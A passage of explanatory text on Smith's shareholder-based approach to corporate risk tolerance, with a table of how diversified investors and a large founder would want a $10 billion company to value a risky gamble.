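Smith starts from the shareholders instead, because managers have a legal duty to act in their interests. Investors who spread their savings over many companies bear little of any one company's risk, so they want each company to be bold. The next table shows how different shareholders would want the $10 billion company to value an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $600 million.

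| Shareholder | Own risk tolerance | Tolerance they want the company to have | Value they want it to put on the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with $10,000 of shares | $50,000 | $50 billion | +$194 million |
| Investor with $100,000 of shares | $50,000 | $5 billion | +$136 million |
| Founder with 20% of the company | $100 million | $500 million | −$273 million |

Smith proves that a company acting for its shareholders must value a gamble somewhere between the lowest and highest of these figures. If all the shareholders were like the two investors, the company would have to accept the gamble. The 20% rule gives a risk tolerance of $2 billion and values the gamble at only $44 million, which is too cautious for both investors. With the founder included, the company could justify either accepting or rejecting the gamble.

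Smith's result applies only to gambles that are independent of the shareholders' other risks. If a thousand AIs invested the company's money in the stock market and lost some of it, a shareholder who also owned stock in many other companies would probably lose money on those at the same time.

The founder objects because they hold so much of one company. If they sold shares until their stake fell below about 6.5%, and their risk tolerance stayed the same, they would want the company to accept the gamble too.
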